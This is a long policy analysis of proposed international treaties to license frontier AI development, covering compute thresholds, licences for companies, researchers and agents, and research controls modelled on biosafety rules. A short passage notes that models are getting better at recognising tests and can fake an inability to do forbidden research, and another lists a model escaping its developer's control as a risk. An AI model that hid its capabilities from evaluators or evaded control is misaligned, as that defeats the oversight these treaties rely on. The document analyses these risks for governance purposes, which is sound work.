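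One version of the standards would require countries to set up a "jurisdictional licensing regime". Tarn would need a company licence, and to get it would have to show that its systems were secure and document its past compliance. It would need a second licence to develop and deploy its model, and would have to submit details of the training procedure, data and hardware in advance. The data centre would need its own licence, and could not sell computing power to unlicensed companies or for unlicensed projects. These layers resemble those of the narcotics convention. The rule for data centres may be the most useful, because a private business that could lose its own licence would have a reason to turn Tarn away.

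Even so, this is not quite a duty to license developers. Trager and colleagues note that the arrangement needs no specific powers granted by treaty, since countries would follow the standards for the sake of trade. A state that chose not to license its developers would not break any commitment, but it would lose its certificate and some of its customers. An optional addition to the scheme would require a country to write the trade restrictions into its own law before it could be certified.

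A country too small to run a technical regulator could ask the international organisation to monitor its companies, while keeping the power to punish them. The scheme excludes AI that a state builds for its military or intelligence services, because Trager and colleagues expect arms control to be slower and harder than regulating civilian AI. A defence ministry could therefore train a model that a private company would not be allowed to train.

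Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reaches a similar arrangement through national rules that grow stricter over time. Companies would first notify the government of a large training run. Later they would also have to submit a risk assessment, perhaps a structured argument that the run was acceptably safe. Eventually each run might need regulators' approval beforehand, as rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments do. Belfield calls this "preapproval", but it is a licence in the strict sense. He says that a run should not go ahead if regulators cannot be assured that its risks are low enough. Regulators might also come to authorise the release of the finished model.

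An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would harmonise and monitor these national systems. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, countries whose systems the agency had not certified could not import advanced chips. Belfield uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which he expects to rise so that it covers only a few models. Tarn's run is about an eighth of that size and would fall below the threshold, but Miotti's draft would prohibit it.

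Belfield's plan depends on governments tightening their rules over time, but they can loosen them. He built partly on President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required American developers to report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Belfield also accepts that his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, made huge concentrations of chips unnecessary.

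### Testing a model while it trains

Scholefield and colleagues recommend a "conditional AI safety treaty". AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries have set up to test advanced models, would set the compute threshold. The institutes or other public bodies would examine models above the threshold during development, with access to their inner workings, and accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and management. If the institutes judged that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the state would have to ensure that its development paused.

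This amounts to licensing if a developer must wait while the institutes are undecided. Suppose Tarn is halfway through training, and the testers have found nothing alarming but are not yet satisfied. Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which suggests Tarn must wait. But they require a pause only once the institutes have determined that the risk is unacceptable, which suggests Tarn may continue. A treaty would have to settle this. If Tarn must wait, it needs a licence that the institutes renew at each test; otherwise, the system is closer to the notice-of-intent schemes that Biber and Ruhl describe.

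The choice matters because the tests are still poor. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's own view that evaluations cannot yet provide confident assurance that a system is safe. An institute might therefore never approve a frontier model if it required convincing evidence of safety, and might hardly ever stop one if it required proof of danger.

The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and Scholefield and colleagues think it would need both the United States and China to be effective. They would not exempt an international laboratory.

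### The convention that governments have signed

The Council of Europe's framework convention, which aims to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, requires much less than any of these proposals. Under Article 1, each party must adopt or maintain "appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures", which should vary with the severity and probability of the harm. Either a licensing law or a system of audits could satisfy that requirement. Article 16 requires parties to assess whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, but each party judges for itself which uses are incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

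Article 3 of the convention lets each party choose whether to apply the convention's principles directly to private companies or to deal with their risks by other suitable means. The convention does not cover national defence. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It therefore probably would not cover Tarn's training run until the company tried the model on people or released it. Parties must report to one another on what they have done, but the convention has no inspectors and no list of activities that need permission.

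### Who could refuse Tarn

| Text | What the state must do | Who decides | Who is covered | Does it need licences? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | Regulate or ban what worries the experts; limit the number of risky laboratories | A body of experts, which the parties can overrule | Scientists and laboratories in three fields, public or private | Yes, to enforce the limit on laboratories |
| Miotti | Ban systems above one threshold; regulate those above a lower one | The parties, and later an agency | Civilian and military developers and users | Probably, between the thresholds |
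| Trager and colleagues | Meet common standards to keep a trade certificate | National regulators; an international body certifies the country | Civilian developers and data centres | Yes, by name, in one version |
| Belfield | Regulate large training runs more strictly over time | National regulators, monitored by an agency | Companies training the largest models | Yes, in the later stages |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Have large models tested; pause those that pose unacceptable risk | AI safety institutes | Developers above a threshold, ideally including the military | Only if developers must wait for approval |
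| Scher and colleagues | Limit training runs; ban some research and monitor some | An international body and the member states | Large training runs and restricted research | Probably, for monitored research |
| Council of Europe convention | Take appropriate measures | Each party | Public authorities, and companies by a route each party chooses | No |

Trager and colleagues leave individual licensing decisions to national regulators, partly to protect commercial secrets. States with leading AI companies would worry that an international inspector might pass what he learned to a rival. But the official who rules on Tarn's application then works for a government that may badly want Tarn to succeed. If that official is too lenient, the international body can only threaten the whole country's certificate, because it has no power to cancel Tarn's licence. It may hesitate to cut off a major economy's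 AI trade over one bad decision.

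## Who would need a licence, and from what point

A licensing treaty must specify who or what needs a licence. The law could require individual scientists to get one before they develop AI, or it could require the company to get one. It could also require a licence for each training run, data centre or finished model. Treaty drafters may combine several of these options, and they must also decide at what size or level of danger the requirement begins. Depending on their choices, a national authority might have to review anywhere from ten to ten million applications.

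### What the licence attaches to

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) distinguishes between licensing the development of a frontier model and licensing its deployment, meaning its release for wide use. It adds that at either stage, a state could license the activity or the entity that carries it out. A company might therefore need one licence to train frontier models at all and another for each model it trains.

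Deployment licences are the more familiar kind. A drug company may work on a compound for years, but it cannot sell the drug without testing it properly first. Anderljung and colleagues doubt that a deployment licence is enough for AI models that could cause large-scale harm. Someone might steal or leak a model before its release. Developers also use new models internally and try them out on paid testers, and some may never release a model, preferring to sell what the model invents. A development licence would cover these cases. One precedent is the special certificate that American law requires before anyone test-flies an experimental aircraft. Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licensing for the highest-risk work. In 2023, they thought it might overburden the developers of that year's models.

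*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) points out that an American nuclear reactor developer needs both a construction permit and an operating licence. For AI, it considers approval at three points: before training, before the release of weights, and before customers can use the model through an interface to the developer's own computers. The last two deserve separate treatment because a developer can switch off an interface but cannot recall published weights.

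*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, by the legal research institute LawAI, describes a system for licensing AI chips as well as the creation and spread of models. Rules for data centres usually set their limits in operations per second, because the regulator wants to know what a site could do. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (Nvidia AI chips) to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and perform roughly 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), President Biden's 2023 executive order required cloud companies to report clusters above 10^20 operations per second, a limit about 6,000 times as high.

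Proposals for enforcing international AI agreements more often include approval of training runs than licences for developers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals. Four include official approval before training, and two include licences for developers or users. A run has a beginning, an end and a measurable size, so an official can approve or refuse it. But a company does much that matters between runs. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that regulators should watch, for example, how a developer handles secret algorithms or whether it looks out for sabotage by its own staff. It would apply the rules to large companies and counts five to ten at the American frontier, but leaves open how strict the rules should be. With so few companies, a state could easily license each one and also require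 a permit for each large run. The narcotics convention combines licences and permits in this way for drug manufacturers.

Recent US practice has focused on finished models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result an arbitrary licensing regime, because the government had no formal testing process or agreed threshold. Strictly speaking, this was not licensing, since Anthropic had not needed permission to release Fable 5.

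A month later Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a more orderly system, which TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes. Laboratories would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Later, a frontier model would have to pass the tests before its developer could deploy it in the United States, which amounts to a deployment licence. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt. As TechCentral describes it, the plan would not stop a laboratory from training a dangerous model and keeping it for its own use.

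### Licensing people

Many countries license individuals for dangerous work, but the licences test different things.

| Who | What the applicant must show | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilot | Flying experience (at least 1,500 hours under international standards), a theory examination, a flight test and medical fitness | Subject to regular medical and skill checks |
| American reactor operator | A written examination, an operating test and medical fitness | Six years, or until the operator leaves the plant's employer |
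| American laboratory worker with access to listed pathogens | No disqualifying record, such as a serious criminal conviction, in a check by the Federal Bureau of Investigation | Three years at most |

Tests for pilots and reactor operators guard mainly against incompetence. An AI researcher who might help to build a forbidden model is dangerous because she is good at her job, so a skills test would achieve little. The pathogen check is a better precedent because it asks whether the state can trust the applicant. But it would miss many of the people who worry treaty designers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists academics who break the rules for ideological reasons among the likely violators, and many such people have clean records.

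A personal licence would still have some uses. An examination could check that researchers know which work the treaty restricts and whom to tell if they find a forbidden result by accident. The authority could also bar one reckless scientist without shutting down her employer. And if the licence lapsed when she changed jobs, as a reactor operator's does, the authority would learn where she went next. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to monitor the employment of some researchers anyway.

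The amount of work licensing would take depends on who counts as a researcher. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates the size of several groups to judge whether states could monitor them. The table adds a rough caseload for each group, assuming that everyone renews each year and that one official can decide 100 applications a year.

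| Group | Estimated number worldwide | Officials needed |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds | Fewer than 10 |
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | About 5,000 | 50 |
| People who attend the main AI conferences | About 70,000 | 700 |
| Employees of the main chip and hardware companies | About 1 million | 10,000 |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions | 100,000 for every 10 million people |

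These are rough estimates. For the figure of 5,000, Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors named in publications about six companies' models, then nearly doubled that number to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI that publish too little to count. Such lists omit anyone who has since left and may credit people who did no research. The figure for basic knowledge draws on counts such as the 8 million users of Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and the 4.8 million people who have taken a well-known online course. In his later paper, Scher calls tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate of the number of researchers who matter.

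Licensing those 5,000 people individually would take only a small agency of fifty officials, but it would add little to licensing their employers. A few companies employ nearly all of them and could give the authority their names. Personal licences are more useful for people outside the large companies, such as academics, students and researchers who have left to work alone. To reach them, the authority would have to license a group like the conference crowd, which is 14 times as large and includes many people whose work has nothing to do with frontier models.

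Careless wording could make the scheme far larger by covering users as well as developers. Miotti would require "any entity developing or using" a system between his two thresholds to show that it follows the rules. If a state turned that into a licensing duty, a shop whose website used such a model to answer customers would need a licence.

### When AI agents do the research

All these counts assume that people do the research, but AI companies increasingly give it to agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little help. According to Scher, people are still important to AI research, but AI systems will probably do a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time any treaty takes effect. If so, a scheme that licensed only people would miss much of the research.

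An AI agent cannot sensibly hold a licence. It is not a legal person, it has no career to lose, and its operator can copy it at will. If a company runs 10,000 copies of one agent over a weekend, it is unclear whether a scheme that counts researchers should count one new researcher or 10,000. The company should therefore hold the licence, which could specify the model, the chips it may run on and perhaps the number of copies.

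A state could also require a named person to be responsible for the agents' work. The senior operator has a similar role under American reactor rules and needs a separate licence to direct other operators. But a senior operator supervises a handful of people in a control room, and nobody at Tarn could read what 10,000 agents did in a weekend. Tarn would probably use other AI systems to check the agents, and the authority would then have to decide whether to trust those systems.

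Another approach is to approve the model that does the research. Scher considers making chips run only approved models, and prefers a list of allowed models to a list of forbidden ones because it is hard to rule out that a given model could do forbidden research. A model would pass the test for approval if it could not do such research, but that inability is easy to fake. Evaluators cannot yet establish the upper limit of what a model can do, and models are getting better at recognising when someone is testing them.

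Scher also expects automation to change what states need to watch. A secret project today needs both skilled people and computing power. Once AI systems can do the research, computing power alone may be enough, and licences for people would then lose much of their value. Agents are also harder to detect than human researchers, especially if they are small enough to run on consumer hardware. But monitoring AI systems closely would raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring scientists closely.

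### Compute thresholds in the draft and in law

A licence for training runs needs a trigger that officials can apply before training starts. Scher and colleagues would rather limit training by what the resulting model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that, so they use training compute as a proxy. Tarn's planned run, at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, would exceed both of the main thresholds in their draft.

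| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | What applies above it | Does it cover Tarn's run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft by Scher and colleagues, monitored threshold | 10^22 | Advance report, approval by inspectors and monitoring | Yes, but the ban below takes over |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues, strict threshold | 10^24 | A ban | Yes |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | A presumption of "systemic risk", with duties to assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents | Yes |
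| California and New York laws | 10^26 | Duties for large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents | No |

Only the draft's lower threshold, 10^22 FLOP, works as a licensing requirement. Before a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the state must hand over the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse. The code may use only techniques on an approved list. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission. A cluster of 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24.

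The draft sets a separate limit for models that already exist. If Tarn had finished its model before the agreement took effect, the company could train it further using at most 10^23 FLOP, less than 1 per cent of the compute that went into it. Scher and colleagues chose this approach partly because developers have published the weights of many models above the strict threshold. States cannot stop people using those models, but they can prevent large modifications.

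American rules on frontier AI still vary by state. In *United States*, a summary of those rules, Tam notes that California's law took effect in January 2026 and that New York's follows in January 2027. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Several bills in Congress would go further, but none has passed. President Biden's order, since revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP.

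*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that neither the EU nor the United States has set up an independent technical way to verify the compute that developers report. A company might also stay below a compute threshold by splitting a training run between sites, or by distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one.

Even the unit needs a careful definition, because computers can perform the same calculation at different numerical precisions. Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Developers now do most of their training in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, so a company could argue that hardly any of its operations count. The draft by Scher and colleagues prevents this by counting all operations in whatever format the developer used, or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

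### How a fixed threshold loses its meaning

As algorithms improve, developers can train more capable models without crossing a fixed compute threshold. If methods improve by a factor *g* each year, a run that uses *C* FLOP in *t* years' time will match a run of *C* × *g*^*t* FLOP today. The table applies this to a run at the strict threshold of 10^24 FLOP.

| Years from now | Equivalent today if methods improve threefold a year | Equivalent today if they improve sixfold a year |
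|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^27 |

With threefold progress, a developer could match Tarn's forbidden model after about two years and three months without exceeding the strict threshold. With sixfold progress, it could do so in less than a year and a half. By the fourth year of sixfold progress, a training run at the threshold would be equivalent to 13 times the smallest run that California's law covers today.

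To hold permitted capability at its current level, the treaty body would have to divide the threshold by the same factors. After four years of threefold progress a year, the ban would have to start at about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, almost as low as the point where monitoring now begins. After four years of sixfold progress a year, it would have to start at 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, which 16 H100s could reach in about half a day. The ban would then apply to small laboratories, although the scheme was meant to license a few large companies.

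Threefold is at the low end of the published estimates. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At the top of that range, a 10^24 run a year from now would be equivalent to a 6 × 10^25 run today. Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. However, these figures may overstate what small runs can gain, because some of the most important improvements work differently at different scales. The draft would also ban much of the research that produces these improvements, so progress should slow if states enforced the ban.

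The draft lets the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. This process is much quicker than Miotti's yearly conference. If methods improved sixfold a year, a threshold that was right on the day of one conference would be six times too high by the next. But no procedure can keep up with better methods indefinitely. *The Closing Window* warns that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

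Negotiators should agree on the aim of a licensing threshold before they argue about the number, because the aim determines whether the threshold has to fall over time. It has to fall if the aim is to keep a particular level of capability out of reach. Belfield wants governments to know about frontier training runs and to be sure that each one is safe and secure, and a threshold with that aim could rise as the largest runs grow.

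### Triggers based on capability

A capability threshold avoids this problem because it refers directly to what a model can do, so a treaty that used one would not need a new number each time somebody found a more efficient training method. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use such thresholds. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that each has a safety framework under which certain capabilities trigger stronger security and limits on release. One candidate for a treaty, from Anderljung and colleagues' list of dangerous capabilities, is the ability to help a non-expert make a new biological or chemical weapon.

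Before training, however, there is no model to test. Tarn could forecast what the model will be able to do, and for some years such forecasts had a reasonable basis. Developers made models more capable mainly by enlarging pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, and researchers had found that the results changed in a regular way with its size. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that recent events have undermined this basis for forecasting.

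The main example is reasoning models, which developers make by training a pretrained model further on a large scale and rewarding it for good results. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), thresholds that predated these models would have missed them, although they were plainly at the frontier. The draft by Scher and colleagues counts this later training, but not the computing power a finished model uses to work on a problem or the software developers build around it. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that capabilities increasingly come from both, so a forecast that was accurate for the model alone could be wrong about the product.

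Tests on a finished model also cannot rule out a dangerous capability, although they can reveal one. If a model fails to tell examiners how to make a nerve agent, they may have asked badly, or somebody may later train it to do better. A rule that required a licence only for models with proven dangerous capabilities would exempt many doubtful cases.

This limits what can trigger the need for a training licence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists four kinds of trigger, based on the developer, the cost, the model and its impact. Before training, an official can find out how many people Tarn employs and how much it plans to spend. Test scores and the number of commercial users are available only afterwards, so they suit decisions about release.

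Anthropic has combined several of these in a draft federal bill, which it has shared with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the framework behind the bill, which would cover a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeded $1 billion. Under the bill, the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model if officials could foresee that it might soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or badly hurt over 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. This is weaker than a licence, because the developer may proceed unless the government persuades the judge. The framework would also not cover a company below both financial thresholds, even if its model were very dangerous.

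A licensing treaty could use compute to decide who must apply, and capability to decide whether the work may continue. The draft by Scher and colleagues does some of this for the runs it allows. Inspectors can ask for copies of the model during training, and the technical body can pause the run if the copies show worrying capabilities. Much like a reactor builder, Tarn would then have permission to start but no assurance of being allowed to operate. A team whose research needed too little compute to require the first licence would never reach the capability tests.

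## Sorting AI research into free, controlled and banned

Some AI research needs too little compute to reach any threshold, so a treaty could cover it only by regulating research itself, and its drafters would have to decide which research to regulate. Article VIII of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft by Scher and colleagues, is a detailed attempt to do this. It leaves most research free, puts some under monitoring and bans the rest. In a licensing system, researchers would need a licence for the monitored work and could not get one for the banned work.

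### Why restrict research as well as compute

Capabilities depend on both compute and methods, so a limit on compute alone would slow AI progress without stopping it. Scher and colleagues reluctantly propose restricting research, which they admit is "normally a bad idea", and cite three risks to justify it.

As AI methods steadily improve, inspectors must find smaller and smaller clusters of chips to keep AI capabilities under the same limit. Eventually home computers would be powerful enough to be dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that states could monitor them and think doing so would be wrong.

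Progress can also jump. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone was equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. A treaty body can anticipate steady progress and lower its thresholds, but it may have little warning of a jump. They worry especially about methods that get much more out of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) or out of the compute a model uses to answer a question.

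The last risk is a new AI paradigm. Today's leading models all come from deep learning, which trains large networks of weights. Scher and colleagues expect that other approaches would probably need far less compute. If one of them succeeded, thresholds designed for deep learning would be of little use.

Some evidence suggests that small experiments matter. Scher cites a study by his colleague Peter Barnett of the new methods behind two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these methods with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips, or around 10^21 FLOP. The draft's compute rules would not have covered that half, because they would let anyone keep twice as many chips unmonitored and would require approval only for runs ten times as large.

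This evidence also counts against a research ban, because inspectors cannot monitor how people use eight chips if they cannot find them. Scher replies that most people and companies obey the law, and that investors would avoid illegal work. He guesses that a ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

He also notes that many ideas that work on a small scale fail in large models. A secret team would therefore need larger runs, which are easier to detect, to find out which of its ideas work. But this weakens the case for a separate research ban, since a limit on compute would already prevent many of those tests. The case for a ban is strongest for new paradigms, which might never need a large run.

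### What Article VIII restricts

Article VIII covers only research that would "materially advance" AI towards superintelligence or undermine the checks on compliance. It gives four examples:

- methods for training general-purpose AI that would significantly increase its capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the compute needed;
- methods for training AI across scattered sites, outside monitored facilities, or for evading the compute thresholds;
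- advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components;
- designs for more powerful or more efficient AI chips.

The middle two and the last mainly protect the inspectors' work. Inspectors might, for example, allow only slow connections between groups of chips, so that the groups could run finished models but not exchange data fast enough to train a large one together. A training method that tolerated slow connections would defeat this check. More efficient chips use less electricity for the same work, so a data centre full of them would be easier to hide.

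Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, stays free as long as it does not advance general cognitive capabilities. The draft explicitly encourages this research.

The treaty's technical body has a Research Controls division, with a representative from each party. The division classifies all restricted research as controlled or banned. Article VIII gives it no criteria for choosing between them, so a government could ratify the treaty without knowing whether its chip designers would have to file reports or stop work. In his later paper, Scher treats the choice of which research to restrict as a separate question.

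Each party must monitor controlled research on its territory and make it available to the division for review. It must not conduct banned research, and must prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from doing so. It must not help with banned research elsewhere, for instance by funding it or supplying chips. The rule against helping is meant for cases where a company in one country hires a worker in a second country to operate chips in a third. Under Article IX, a domestic agency explains the categories to researchers and penalises those who do banned work.

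None of this requires permission before controlled research starts. A state could let Tarn begin a project and read about it afterwards. Scher's later paper lists advance registration and review of research plans as possible checks. If Tarn had to wait for the result of that review, it would in effect need a licence.

The division may redefine restricted research or move the line between controlled and banned, either on its own initiative or at the request of a researcher, organisation or party. The United States and China can each veto its decisions. Other parties have a seat in the division but no veto, so they would have to ban whatever it banned. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can also move the line at once, under the same 30-day rule that applies to compute thresholds. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, fundamental changes require a formal amendment.

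Article VIII requires changes to follow the process in Article III, but the passage in Article III on ordinary changes omits Article VIII from the list of articles it applies to. Only the emergency power mentions Article VIII. This is probably a drafting oversight, but a scientist prosecuted under a new definition could argue that nobody had the power to adopt it.

### The broader version

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would cause human extinction. The book's website has its own draft treaty, whose Article VIII restricts much more research than the report by Scher and colleagues does but divides the restricted research into the same two categories, controlled and banned.

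| Research | Report by Scher and colleagues | Version published with the book |
|---|---|---|
| Better training methods | Restricted if the gain is significant or dramatic | Restricted if they improve capability or efficiency at all |
| Training on scattered or ordinary computers | Restricted if it would allow superintelligence outside monitored facilities, or evade the thresholds | Restricted |
| AI other than machine learning | Restricted if it would materially advance AI towards superintelligence | Restricted |
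| AI chips | Restricted | Restricted |
| Specific applications | Free unless they advance general capabilities | No exemption |

The book's version deals better with steady progress. If twelve teams each make training 10 per cent more efficient, their methods together reduce the compute needed by a factor of three, though no single improvement is dramatic. All twelve methods might be free under the report's wording. The book's version would restrict them all, along with the routine work of any engineer who found a slightly better way to divide a training run among chips.

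Its rule on other paradigms is broader still. Both drafts define AI as a computational system that performs tasks requiring, among other things, planning. Under the book's version, a researcher who improved software for planning train timetables could need monitoring even if the software learned nothing from data. Scher and colleagues concede that the definition may be too broad and say it should not cover obviously safe programs such as spellcheckers.

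Restricting a broad range of research need not mean banning it, because the division can put any restricted research in the controlled category. But everyone doing that research would be monitored, and the division would decide whether they could continue.

### Five hard cases

Suppose a researcher at Tarn is studying how a model does arithmetic. This is interpretability research, a major part of AI safety work that tries to explain what happens inside a model. She discovers that much of the model contributes nothing during most of its training, and a colleague finds a way to skip those parts, saving a third of the compute. Her study was free when she began it. The book's version would restrict the shortcut, but it is unclear whether saving a third counts as "dramatic" under the report's version. Neither version exempts safety research.

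Both the report and If Anyone Builds It's *Article IX* require states to set up a secure way to report accidental discoveries, so she could report the shortcut and the division might ban it. It is less clear what should happen to her original study, since anyone who read it might find the shortcut again. Controlled status seems to fit both best, because she could then continue under supervision.

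A cheaper way to run existing models is harder to classify. The report's Article VIII mentions only training methods, which suggests that such work is free, but the notes to the article say that the ban must also cover inference, the running of a finished model. The version in *If Anyone Builds It* restricts gains in the efficiency of "use", but only when they come from methods used to create frontier models, and its Article II excludes methods that do not change a model's weights. Under that version, Tarn could freely save money by storing answers to common questions, but might be restricted from saving the same amount by rounding the weights to fewer digits.

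Research that makes AI slightly cheaper to run should probably be in the free category, since the agreement is supposed to let people go on using today's AI. Research that makes it much cheaper to run is better controlled. A model can often solve harder problems when it uses more compute on each, so a method that made it ten times cheaper to run could also make it more capable.

Suppose a hospital builds a model to find tumours on scans and invents a training method that also works for general-purpose AI. Under the report, the tumour model is free, but the method loses the exemption for specific applications if it advances general capabilities. A method that only reduced the compute needed for training might keep the exemption, but another part of the same article restricts dramatic savings in compute, and the draft does not specify which rule prevails. The book's version would restrict the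 method and probably not the model.

The sensible answer is to leave the model free and control the method. But the hospital might not know its method was general until someone tried it on other data, and that test could itself be restricted research. The draft also lets the technical body permit large training runs for medical purposes, but makes no matching exception to its list of approved techniques. The hospital could therefore get permission for a run above 10^22 FLOP and still be unable to use its own method in it.

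Safety training can make a model more useful as well as safer. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained on human feedback to those of GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times its size. The book's version would restrict a new method of this kind, because its definition includes training done after the main run. Under the report, the method's status depends on whether following instructions better counts as a capability, or whether the training only brings out what the model could already do.

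Safety research belongs in the controlled category. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions only after years of successful research on alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Banning safety research would block the progress needed to lift them, and leaving it entirely free would tempt developers to label their ordinary work as safety research.

A university course that explains how language models work should be free, while a seminar in which students try to invent better training methods is research. A lecture on a method that the division has since banned is harder to classify. Both versions forbid the parties to share banned research by teaching it, but neither specifies whether this applies to results published before the treaty. The rule binds states, which must stop private universities from conducting banned research, but a lecture may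 not count as research, so a lecturer at a private university may fall outside the ban.

### How American policy sorts biology

The United States has been trying for more than a decade to draw similar lines in biology. In 2014 it paused funding for some gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a pathogen so that, for example, it spreads more easily. Scher points out in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025) that the pause applied only to government funding, though people often describe it as a pause in the research itself.

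The latest policy also works mainly through funding. It replaces rules from 2024 and forbids federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from the federal health department's preparedness office (ASPR). Research is dangerous if it "seeks, achieves, or carries a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society (Cobb, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, 2026). The outcomes include making a pathogen more transmissible, making vaccines less effective against it, and recreating an extinct pathogen.

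A wider category covers research that could lead to one of these outcomes. Scientists and their institutions must identify such projects, weigh the risks against the benefits and write a plan to reduce the risks. The projects then undergo further review, and a single independent board will serve all federal agencies. This resembles the division into free, controlled and banned, except that privately funded scientists may have more freedom, though Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research* reports that the policy may affect their work too.

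The biological definition has a clear advantage over Article VIII because it covers what researchers are trying to do as well as what they achieve. A virologist who tries to make a virus spread faster counts as doing dangerous research even if she fails. Article VIII defines restricted research by what it "would" do, so a team at Tarn that tried to cut training compute tenfold and failed could claim that its research was never restricted. The drafters of an AI treaty could close this gap by copying the biological wording.

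Cobb also notes that earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, whereas the new policy is based on the possible consequences of the research. Lists can omit new dangers, as the chemical treaty's schedules omitted Novichok. But a scientist can check a list in a minute, while competent reviewers may disagree about consequences.

The policy was late and remains disputed. President Trump ordered it in May 2025, but the White House missed its deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. Meanwhile NIH, the main American funder of medical research, had suspended projects that might count as dangerous. The policy appeared in July 2026, but NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps those projects on hold until the new review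 system is ready. Agencies have until late October to set up the review board and until late November to publish their guidance. Some scientists will have waited well over a year to learn which category their work falls into.

Infectious disease experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) also object to the policy itself, arguing that it could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the policy sets up a group to monitor the use of AI in biology but does not ban AI from hazardous projects.

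### Can anyone tell in advance?

These categories all depend on what research is for or what it will do, and critics can fairly object that nobody knows this beforehand. For example, when Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, they presented it mainly as a better way to translate between languages. An official applying the report's version of Article VIII would have had good reason to treat it as work on a specific application and leave it free, yet Scher and colleagues use it as their example of a sudden jump.

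Biology has had similar surprises. In 2021 NIH told Congress about an experiment it had funded in Wuhan, China, in which mice infected with an altered bat coronavirus became sicker than mice infected with the original. NIH called the result unexpected. It had approved the work without the strictest review because nobody had shown that these bat viruses could infect people.

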